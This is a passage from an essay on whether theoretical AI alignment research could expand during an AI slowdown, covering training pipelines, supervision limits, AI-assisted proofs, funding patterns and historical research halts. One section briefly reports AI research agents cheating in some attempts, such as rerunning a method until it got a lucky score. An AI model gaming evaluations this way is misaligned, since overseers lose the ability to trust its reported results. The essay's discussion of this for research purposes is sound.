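| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 |
| Interested in empirical work | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 |
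| Interested in theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 |

Applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 36 may have gone to mentors who do experiments. Even so, 687 applicants were interested in theory, at least nine times as many people as Arb counted on the eight theoretical agendas. Mentors also judged more of them good enough than the programme could take. Among applicants whom a mentor ranked, 73% of those interested in empirical work got an offer, compared with 48% of those interested in theory. The most likely reason is that there were fewer places with theorist mentors.

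MATS has trained 446 people in four years and reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In a 2025 survey, the benefit alumni cited most often was better research skills, followed by a stronger CV, professional connections and a mentor's reference. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. These figures don't show how many alumni went into theory.

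MATS has also started running three cohorts a year instead of two, partly to train more people. At 120 fellows per cohort, it would train 360 people a year, more than half the size of the field in 2025. So the field can give a few hundred people a short introduction, but turning them into independent theorists is much harder.

### Supervisors

The field is mainly short of people who can supervise. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that many organisations could not grow quickly even when they had the money. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. Employers therefore prefer people who can already work alone, and turn away beginners who might have become supervisors later.

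Suppose a slow agenda has ten senior researchers, each of whom trains two people at a time, and training takes three years. If everyone who finishes stays and becomes a supervisor, the group has 30 seniors after three years and 90 after six. If only a share p of the trainees stay and supervise, the number of seniors is multiplied by 1 + 2p every three years.

| Years from the start | Seniors if all trainees stay | Seniors if half stay |
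|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 6 | 90 | 40 |
| 9 | 270 | 80 |

The second column of results amounts to 26% growth a year, close to the whole safety field's growth rate between 2018 and 2025. Two trainees per mentor is also fairly generous, since MATS has only 1.2 fellows per mentor.

The answer depends heavily on how long the slowdown lasts. Nobody would finish training during two years of pacing, and the training would take time away from research. If each trainee needed a day of a supervisor's week, ten supervisors would lose eight years of full-time work between them over the two years, although the trainees would make up for some of it. In a ten-year halt, the same investment could produce a group many times larger.

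Choosing recruits who need less training would help even more than having each senior supervise more people. If each senior took three trainees instead of two, the group could quadruple in three years. If each senior took two trainees but training took one year instead of three, the group could grow 27-fold in the same period. This is another reason to start with recruits who already know the relevant mathematics.

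### Problems, tests and jobs

A supervisor can take on more people if there are well-defined problems to give them. MATS distinguishes "iterators", who run experiments quickly within an existing programme, from "connectors", who create new lines of research. Most safety organisations currently want iterators, but a slow agenda often has little for them to do.

ARC is better placed than most to take on newcomers, because an able probabilist could work on one of its estimation problems independently and would know whether they had solved it. In agent foundations, a newcomer needs almost as much judgement as their supervisor to find the right definition. Ten people could try ten definitions at once, but somebody would then have to decide which was best.

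The field has no agreed way to judge newcomers' work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging" even in near-term work, where researchers can at least measure common failures such as deception.

Without an agreed test, it is hard to choose between newcomers as well as between ideas. Employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. These employers rely heavily on references from researchers they know and trust. In a slow agenda, the person writing the reference may not know whether the newcomer's work was good either.

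Rapid growth would add to the problem. In a group that had just tripled in size, two thirds of the supervisors would be newly trained themselves. Most of the group would have learned the subject from the founders, and few people would have the experience to object if the founders had made a mistake. Belrose's fear that untested theory leads a field astray applies more strongly to a field that grows this quickly.

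Newcomers also need jobs after training. On 17 June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 advertised jobs at eight safety organisations. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. For comparison, a single MATS cohort has about 120 fellows. The true number of jobs is higher, because organisations fill many without advertising them and the count leaves out the frontier labs.

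Some fellows can put off the search. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one. That may be enough time to finish a paper on ARC's estimators, but it is not enough to become a senior theorist.

Employers complain of the opposite problem. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, reports that many safety organisations cannot find enough of the right people and that substantial funding is available for good projects. Her colleagues who advise career changers find that many drop out once they see how much work the change takes. Both accounts can be true, because the vacancies are mostly for people the field has not yet trained.

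Advice to newcomers also directs them away from theory. Rodriguez reports that Claire Zabel, who leads a major funder's work on scenarios with little time left, thinks most people should influence AI companies, influence policy that can move fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. Zabel points out that if the deadline is a year away, someone who needs three months to switch has only nine months left for useful work. In a ten-year halt, even three years of training would leave seven years for research.

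### Two sudden expansions

The best-known example of a scientific field suddenly gaining many trained people is American mathematics after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and over 300 of them settled in the United States. They needed no training, and they brought results that Americans had barely seen, because the two countries' mathematicians had worked in near isolation from each other for decades.

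The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened next in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians had been strong in some topics, such as differential equations, and weaker in others, such as statistics, so Borjas and Doran could compare American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped heavily with Soviet work to those whose work did not.

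Those with the most overlap began to publish less. They became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing altogether, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The newcomers' output roughly made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total amount of mathematics done in America. University posts and journal pages were limited, so the newcomers partly displaced existing mathematicians.

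Displacement would be less of a worry for slow agendas because they have so few people to displace. But newcomers would find it harder to start than in an established field. An expert on differential equations could arrive in Boston and start on a recognised problem at once, whereas in agent foundations the same person would first have to learn what the problems were. The number of posts would limit both fields. If Kosoy's group still had money for only two people, ten excellent applicants would not make it any larger.

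Congress roughly doubled the budget of the US National Institutes of Health in five years, from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Universities put up new buildings, hired scientists whose salaries depended on grants, and took on more students and postdoctoral researchers to do the research.

Then the budget stopped growing and began to lose value to inflation, just as many of the new scientists were ready to apply for their own grants. Applications nearly doubled between 1998 and 2006, and the share that succeeded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006. Scientists were typically over 40 when they won their first major grant.

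Part of the trouble was that a student who started a doctorate in 1999, encouraged by the growing budget, would probably have finished after the growth had ended. *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner and colleagues, 2014) traced the wider problem to an assumption that rapid growth would never end. A system built on that assumption trains many more scientists than it has permanent posts for.

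The same thing could happen to slow agendas. In the example above, each supervisor trains two people every three years, or 20 over a 30-year career. Once the field stops growing, only one of those 20 can take over the supervisor's post. If funding for theory came with a slowdown and disappeared when it ended, the people who had just finished training would suffer first. A smaller increase that lasted 15 years would probably produce more experienced theorists than a large one that lasted five.

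### Could AI systems do the work?

AI might make this slow training less necessary. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Astra solved ten major open problems in mathematics. It proved that non-sofic groups exist, so some systems of symmetries cannot be approximated by rearrangements of finitely many objects. It also settled Ehrhart's volume conjecture, from the 1960s, by finding the maximum volume, in any number of dimensions, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices.

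By September, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had written in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that language models could solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. He was introducing a declaration signed by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics. Later that year, OpenAI gave a newer model simple prompts on 4,000 open problems and released 722 papers.

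AI's ability to find proofs could speed up any agenda that can state precise theorems. For example, once Kosoy's group has written down an alignment method and its assumptions, AI is now very well suited to finding the proof. Part of ARC's work is similar. A small group that once needed a dozen mathematicians to work through its list of conjectures may soon need only a computing budget.

AI helps less when the difficulty is finding the right definitions. OpenAI's model wrote its ten proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This confirms that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, but as Mowshowitz points out, people still have to make sure that the theorem is the one they meant. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what Ehrhart's conjecture was asking, but there is still no agreed definition of what it means for an AI to pass on its goals intact.

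*Slopocalypse*, a blog post criticizing the 722 papers, makes the related complaint that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems, but the solutions are only a proxy for the new understanding they really want. An agent foundations researcher with many correct theorems about a bad definition of agency would be in much the same position.

Still, quick AI proofs could help with definitions too. A theorist could propose a definition, ask an AI to work out what follows from it, and drop it the next morning if the consequences were absurd. Without AI, finding the flaw might have taken months. The theorist would still need to recognise absurd consequences and think of better definitions, but would get far more practice at both.

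### Trials on alignment research

AI has already done some work of this kind. Resolution, Irving's research organisation, wanted a computer-checked version of a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. Roughly, the theorem shows how to construct a smooth replacement for a shape that has sharp points or crosses itself. Resolution uses it in singular learning theory, an attempt to use the geometry of neural networks' errors to explain how the networks generalise.

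Clark (2026) describes the formalization process in *Import AI 478*. One researcher and several AI agents wrote a short plan that people could follow and a detailed 112-page plan, divided into small steps that stayed close to the published proofs. A coordinating agent then assigned the steps to other agents, which did the mathematics, wrote it in Lean, or checked that the work was on track. The project produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

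Resolution says that it has already used the result to extend parts of the theory. $135,000 is about a third of what Kosoy's group spent in a year, and a team of people would have taken far longer than a week. But the agents were translating a theorem that mathematicians had understood for 60 years. The trial is good evidence that AI can take over the laborious parts of a theoretical agenda, but little evidence of whether it could have chosen the theorem.

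A larger trial, published in August, dealt with near-term work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents built on Claude could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, looked at the score and tried again. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one.

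The agents' methods also did better than those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison favours the agents, because they made many attempts and kept the best. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the researchers could not revise their ideas after handing them in.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because researchers can measure them. They contrast these failures with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it really knows, a problem that Christiano and others posed in 2021. The difference matters because AI agents sometimes cheat when they do research. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, including agents that repeated the same method until it got a lucky score. Researchers can catch a lucky score by running the test again,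 but they have no such test for a misleading argument about the nature of agency.

AI may therefore speed up near-term safety work more than slow theory, at least at first. This could draw people toward either kind of work. A funder may prefer near-term work because each dollar now buys more of it. But if AIs can do most of that work, human researchers will be more useful on the problems AIs handle badly. For this reason, most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expect connectors to become more valuable within two years.

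### Preparing problems for AI to take up

Human theorists could also clarify questions for AIs to take up later. Vladimir Nesov makes this case for unfinished theory in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*. Without such a starting point, people would have to trust the AIs to decide what is worth studying. Clearer theory also makes it easier for people to tell whether the AIs are developing it sensibly.

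If Nesov is right, a short slowdown could help slow agendas more than the training example suggests. Two years is too short to train a senior theorist, but it could be long enough for existing senior theorists to make a vague question precise.

The trial by Chen and colleagues is weak evidence against Nesov's argument, which is about choosing the research question. The agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas, but they already had a clear question and a score to improve, so human guidance had little to add. A more serious objection, from one of Nesov's critics, is that current theory may point in the wrong direction. AIs given that theory could then pursue a mistake faster and more thoroughly than people could.

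The AIs will also need computing power, and another critic expects labs to use most of their chips on their own projects once AI can do research. Theorists who relied on public models would then fall too far behind to compete, unless a lab gave them some of its computing power. A defender of Nesov's argument replies that no single lab controls the supply, so theorists could still compete if just one lab with a leading model kept selling access.

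Mathematical results from 2026 so far suggest that a small non-profit can pay for useful theoretical work without special access from a lab. After Astra proved that non-sofic groups exist, two models that were already available to the public also proved this through their ordinary chat interfaces. A small non-profit could also afford the prices, which were $2,000 for ten famous problems and $135,000 for 600,000 lines of Lean.

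That could change if labs stopped selling their best models, perhaps because the models had become too good at cyberattacks. When AI is improving quickly, even a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with much weaker tools. A slowdown would narrow this gap, because the labs' private models would not get as far ahead. The critic is more likely to be right about plans such as Kokotajlo's, because no outside group could pay for a billion AI researchers.

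Computing power would not remove the need for experienced people either. MATS heard that senior engineers get far more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code because they can't see its flaws. The same is likely true of theory. Someone with ten years of experience in agent foundations could have AIs explore a dozen definitions and reject eleven of them, while a newcomer might choose a definition because its proofs look impressive.

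So AI will probably increase the output of the few dozen existing theorists before it enables the field to take on hundreds more. It may even reduce the openings for beginners, since organisations expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. That might not matter during two years of pacing, but in a halt of several decades, a group that used AIs instead of training juniors would eventually have nobody left who could check the AIs' work.

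## Would funders pay for work that shows no early results?

Slow alignment agendas are cheap. Arb Research counted 14 to 73 full-time researchers on eight theoretical agendas. If each researcher costs about $200,000 a year, as in Kosoy's group, the eight agendas together cost $3–15 million a year. Funders outside the labs could easily afford that in 2026. It is less clear that they would keep paying for ten years if the first five produced little progress they could recognise.

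### Who pays for alignment research

The largest funder outside the labs is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

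Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution, a group led by Geoffrey Irving that does a lot of theory. Resolution will receive $108 million, plus up to $52 million more depending on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs, according to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. It plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Its work might include learning theory, agent foundations and the kind of estimation problem that ARC studies.

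Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation.

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, foundations and AI companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round received more than 800 applications, of which 60 were chosen. These projects received £27 million in total, or about £450,000 each on average. Several are theoretical. For example, economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control an AI, and researchers at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

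The institute planned to take applications for a second round in summer 2026. It now considers a similar programme unlikely that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Meanwhile, some of the team that ran the fund left to help found Resolution. ARIA's Safeguarded AI, the other large British programme, runs until late 2027 and has prioritised practical tools and cybersecurity since it changed course.

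The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large part of OpenAI, could outspend all of these. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #161 Part 2*, puts its assets at over $100 billion. The foundation promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year on curing diseases, the economic effects of AI, community programmes and "AI resilience". Mowshowitz complains that this is less than 1% of its assets, when foundations normally have to spend 5% a year, and that most of the money has nothing to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

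The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience work includes a programme on model safety, for which it lists independent testing, industry standards and "foundational research". Foundational research could include theory, but the Foundation describes AI resilience as a whole as support for "practical technical solutions". The Foundation has advertised for the programme's first grantmaker in *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, and that person's taste may affect theorists' chances of funding more than the official description does.

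Smaller funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and small groups. They often support the same organisations as Coefficient Giving. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. In April, Mowshowitz encouraged people whose projects needed money to apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (*AI #163*), especially if they had a registered American charity, which a theorist working alone usually doesn't have.

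### How much reaches slow agendas

The share of money that goes to slow agendas depends mostly on how we count Resolution. Much of its work is theoretical, and it funds mostly the same mathematics as the slow agendas, but on a much shorter schedule because it thinks superintelligence may arrive within a few years. It wants AI to speed up the theory enough to be ready by then. It also expects some ideas from long-horizon agendas, such as agent foundations, to improve existing methods well before anyone completes those agendas.

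If we count all of Resolution's grant and Tsimerman's institute, theory gets up to 17% of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. If we count only the agendas in Arb's survey, the share is 0.3–1.5%, even if Coefficient Giving pays for every researcher on them. Both figures are rough because a commitment made in 2026 can cover several years, and the first may leave out smaller theory grants. The second figure is low partly because there are few theorists to fund.

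Grants are also short compared with the work. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers funding for one to three years. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a joint call with Schmidt Sciences about the risks of many AIs interacting, offers one or two years. Coefficient Giving expected projects to last six months to two years in its call for work in a neighbouring field, AI tools that improve important decisions. Its largest recent grants to established groups are not much longer.

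| Grant or call | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, tools for decisions | $100,000 to $1 million each | 6 months to 2 years |
| Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences | Up to $1 million each | 1 to 2 years |
| Schmidt Sciences, trustworthy AI | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to over $5 million | 1 to 3 years |
| Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a technical safety group | Over $70 million | 2 years |
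| Coefficient Giving to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress | $68 million | 3 years |

A group that funders already trust can expect another grant when the first runs out. Epoch's $68 million was a renewal, and more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four years. A new theory group would have to make its case for renewal after a year or two, when it might have only a better statement of the problem to show.

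### Why funders prefer results they can recognise

A legible result is one that people outside a specialty can recognise as progress. If a new monitor catches twice as many cheating agents as the old one, a funder can see that the money did some good. But the funder would probably have to ask a specialist whether a theorist's new definition of agency is better than the one it replaces.

Funders do ask experts for their opinions. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes how fellows who work with the funder's grantmakers interview outside experts and gather opinions from many people. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project instead of choosing all the projects itself, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* lists as an advantage that experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals. This works well when there are many independent experts.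 But Arb counted only three people working on the learning-theoretic agenda, so a funder who wants an expert opinion on it must ask the applicants, their friends or theorists who compete with them for money.

Grantmakers also have to justify their choices to someone, such as a donor, a board or a minister. The UK AI Security Institute judged every application partly on "feasibility" and "actionability". It then worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans, budgets and explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI. A mathematician could describe next year's work in this way, but would have to guess at the rest of a 15-year programme. If the programme failed, the grantmaker would have little evidence that backing it had been reasonable.

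The small size of theory groups is another problem. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it would take 2,500 groups like Kosoy's to spend $1 billion in a year. A small theory group may take as long to assess as a large laboratory, so busy grantmakers have a reason to prefer the laboratory. Resolution could help, since its staff can judge theory and its grant includes a small budget for funding other people's research.

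The second part of Resolution's grant also shows how a funder can support research it lacks the expertise to judge. Coefficient Giving tied the extra $52 million to hiring and computing needs, which it can check without understanding the proofs. But a group can hire excellent people and buy a lot of computing power without making progress on the theory.

Many funders expect very capable AI soon. Coefficient Giving has moved its forecasts earlier and now has a team, led by Claire Zabel, that plans for the possibility of transformative AI within the next few years. Its other AI teams hedge across different forecasts. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations should get money now because they need time to grow.

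A slowdown would weaken only this last reason, but the effect could be large. Suppose a funder sees a 20% chance each year that AI progress makes a project irrelevant. A two-year project then has a 64% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has an 11% chance, so the longer one must be worth about six times as much to have the same expected value. If a slowdown cuts the yearly chance to 5%, the longer project needs to be worth only about 1.5 times as much.

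Suppose the funder also struggles to judge theory, and expects only one in four promising theory projects to be sound. Before the slowdown, a ten-year theory project would have to be worth 24 times as much as a reliable two-year project, and afterwards six times as much. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a slowdown could help theory a great deal and still leave most funders preferring near-term work.

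Some people also doubt that anyone needs the theory. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, who had directed Safeguarded AI, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment made no further progress. A funder who agreed with them would have little reason to pay for theory, however long a slowdown lasted. The incidents later that year may have made this view less common.

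### What happened when forecasts shortened

We can partly test the effect of forecasts by looking at a time when they got shorter. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later, many people concluded that powerful AI would arrive much sooner than they had thought. Over the same period, alignment research turned towards experiments on language models. If shorter forecasts caused this, longer forecasts during a slowdown should bring some of the effort back to theory.

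MIRI stopped sponsoring its theory team in 2024 after losing hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. In 2025, ARIA cited shorter timelines as a reason to seek earlier impact.

But by 2023 researchers had also gained general-purpose models to experiment on. These models would have drawn people and money towards experiments even if everyone had still expected powerful AI to take 50 years. In a slowdown, people would expect powerful AI later, but researchers would still have the models, so the slowdown would probably reverse only part of the shift towards experiments.

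A 2026 grant also counts against a simple link between short forecasts and experimental work. Coefficient Giving's forecasts had shortened again, yet it made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, a group with a strong interest in theory. Resolution had argued that theory no longer had to be slow, because frontier models could now make real theoretical progress. In this case, better AI made theory more attractive to a funder that wanted results soon.

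AI may also make some theoretical work easier for funders to assess. A funder who doesn't understand a proof can still confirm that a computer has checked it. Resolution argues that theory gives better ways to filter automated research, since one proof can be worth a thousand experiments. But it concedes that its theories will be simplified, so even a formal proof about them would leave room for doubt about real systems. The funder would still need an expert to explain whether the theorem matters.

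### What patient funding achieved in biology

Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects in 1980. The reviewers liked two of them but recommended that he drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Capecchi put almost all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he didn't have good evidence in time. He had it within four years, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007.

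In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) use this story to ask whether more scientists would take such risks if their funders tolerated failure. They compared NIH grants with the investigator programme of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American non-profit.

| | Howard Hughes | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually 5 years, typically renewed at least once | Usually 3 to 5 years |
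| What the money is for | A person, who may change direction | A project with agreed results |
| Early failure | The first review is lenient | Renewal is unforgiving |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | Limited |

The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on grants such as those from the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's output changed.

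The Howard Hughes appointments raised the number of papers the scientists published by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% of all papers by 55%, and the number among the top 1% by 97%. The scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This is what one would expect if they were taking bigger risks, and it is harder to explain if Howard Hughes had simply picked the best people.

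The two groups did about equally well for three years after the appointments. The Howard Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, and every alignment grant in the earlier table would have ended by then. A funder who had compared the groups after two years of pacing would have found no benefit from patient funding.

Azoulay and colleagues also found that NIH reviewers scored proposals from Howard Hughes scientists worse than those from the comparison group. The reviewers may have disliked riskier research, or the scientists may have put less effort into applications they didn't need.

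The study has limits even within biology. Howard Hughes did not choose its scientists at random, and its selectors may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH scientists. Azoulay and colleagues were unsure how easily or cheaply the programme could expand, since only exceptional scientists qualify.

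A more important difference from slow alignment agendas is that the Howard Hughes scientists published an average of 29 papers in their first five years, so their funder had plenty of early results to look at. It also had leading biologists to judge them, and it dropped about 15% of scientists after the first term and 28% of the rest after the second. The study is good evidence for five-year grants that tolerate some failure, but much weaker evidence about supporting a theorist for 15 years when nobody can say whether the work is going well.

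### Paying for a campaign instead

Donors who want AI to slow down can fund campaigns for a slowdown instead of research that would use the extra time. MIRI made this choice when it turned from research to policy. According to *Seth Herd's Shortform*, MIRI's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at about 99%. They know that an attempt to stop research on human-level AI will probably fail, but consider it the least hopeless option. Other people who have studied the problem for years, including Paul Christiano, give much lower estimates and so have more reason to keep doing alignment research.

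Simple arithmetic makes campaigning look attractive. Suppose a researcher has n years left in which alignment work can still make a difference. If they campaign instead and delay powerful AI by m years, all p researchers in the field get m extra years. Assuming that everyone is equally productive, the campaign adds more research than the researcher would have done alone if

m × p > n.

In a field of 600 people with five years left, the campaigner needs to delay AI by only three days. If only work on the slow agendas counts, the field has at most 73 people and the delay has to be at least 25 days.

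Three days is still a long delay for one person to cause. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's entire six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by about three days. The argument also fails if too many people accept it, because p falls with each researcher who leaves to campaign. If all the theorists left, the delay would add nothing to the slow agendas.

Campaigning became more rewarding in the autumn of 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI used to struggle to get politicians' attention, but in Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* he describes a meeting in Washington with one member of Congress that grew until about six had come through asking questions. A national poll found that nearly 80% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down or stop. Voters still ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues, so campaigners had plenty to do.

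New donors may also prefer politics to theory. In *The Flood*, Leicht expected many employees of frontier labs to become very rich when their companies went public, and to spend some of that money trying to change AI policy. He warned that Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, so donors might give more than the groups could use well, or decide not to give at all. Some of the money that advocacy groups can't use might be available for research.

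Alignment research and AI policy work don't always compete for money. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* argues that the two goals conflict little and that people concerned about AI can pursue both. This was true of money in 2026, since Coefficient Giving was expanding its technical grants and had hired a new head for its policy work in Washington. Some research money can't move to politics, because the Cooperative AI Foundation bans lobbying and political activity in the projects it funds with Schmidt Sciences. Experienced people are scarcer than money, and time spent briefing Congress leaves them less time for theoretical research.

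The choice also depends on whether donors expect a global pause. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz says that a pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify compliance, and that without a pause it helps more to have companies that take alignment seriously. None of these is a slow alignment agenda. Once a slowdown had started, donors would need to spend less on bringing it about, but supporters would still have to defend it against companies and politicians who wanted to end it.

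Some supporters of a pause don't want more alignment research. Stephen Casper, a Harvard specialist in AI governance, worries less about AI escaping control than about a few companies controlling very powerful AI. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Casper says he would like to halt research on making superintelligent systems follow their creators' goals. A donor who shares this concern might think a successful theory of alignment could make things worse.

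### Donors who own AI shares

Much of the money that could pay for a slow agenda depends on the value of the companies that a slowdown would restrict. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. The estimate is 40 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026. Anthropic has since listed, but Coefficient Giving considers it unclear how much new money will arrive, or when.

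Anthropic has also given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a gift that Mowshowitz includes among the company's costly commitments. The gift is worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion that Anthropic is worth. But public benefit covers far more than alignment, so the fund could spend all of it on other causes.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day it announced its six-week delay. Someone who held $1 billion in shares that morning gained $159 million by the evening, almost exactly the size of Resolution's grant. But the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and WPXI reports that Amodei's essay that day also called for mandatory testing and other regulation. Investors may have reacted to those proposals or to unrelated news, or the whole market may have risen. Separating these causes would require at least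 comparing Anthropic with similar companies on the same day.

A pause of several years would be more likely to push the shares down. If they fell sharply, donors would have less to give just when theorists had the most time. Slow agendas need so little money that they could survive this if donors still wanted to fund them. Even if the expected $40 billion a year fell by 90%, today's slow agendas would need less than 0.4% of what was left. The greater danger is that donors who had lost most of their wealth would cut the projects with the fewest results.

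Donors could protect the work by selling some shares and setting the money aside before a pause began. The slow agendas in Arb's survey cost up to an estimated $15 million a year in total, so $150 million would keep them all going at their present size for ten years. Coefficient Giving promised Resolution slightly more than that after six weeks of discussion.

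## Where did scientists and money go when other fields were halted?

No government has yet stopped frontier AI for several years, so the best evidence about how people would behave comes from halts in other fields. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that people often slow a technology out of caution, citing genetic engineering and nuclear energy. Grace also lists moving resources into theory as one way to slow AI, which means somebody would have to arrange the move.

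In four of the five cases below, nobody arranged a large-scale shift of scientists and money. The exception was the American halt to nuclear tests, after which the government spent billions of dollars a year on long-term research.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes from animal viruses or new resistance to antibiotics. The group had no evidence of harm, but nobody could predict how the new molecules would behave.

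Biologists kept to this voluntary moratorium for seven months. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. They needed no special funding in the meantime, because they still had their grants and salaries and could continue with experiments the moratorium didn't cover.

The seven-month moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments mainly led to rules, and the NIH published its first guidelines in June 1976. Berg's group had also asked the NIH to run experiments on the hazards, but the moratorium was too short for much of that work, and most of the safety research came afterward.

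In one project, Roy Curtiss, a geneticist in Alabama, spent more than a year making a safer bacterium by weakening a laboratory strain until it could not survive without chemicals it would rarely encounter outside the laboratory. In another, NIH scientists tested the danger directly by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into bacteria and feeding the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, dates the polyoma experiment in his memoir to 1976–77, at least a year after Asilomar.

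The episode led to practical safety research that took a few years at most. Biologists had good reason to do it because reassuring results would help loosen the guidelines. The NIH made a major revision to the rules in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By then, scientists had gone back to the work they had wanted to do in 1974 and had carried out more than 250 investigations using recombinant DNA.

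### Risky virus research, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities. Some virologists use it to learn which mutations would let bird flu spread among people. In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the United States stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more likely to spread among them through the air. According to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), the government also stopped work under contract and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. It intended to finish reviewing the research in 12 months, but the pause lasted three years and two months.

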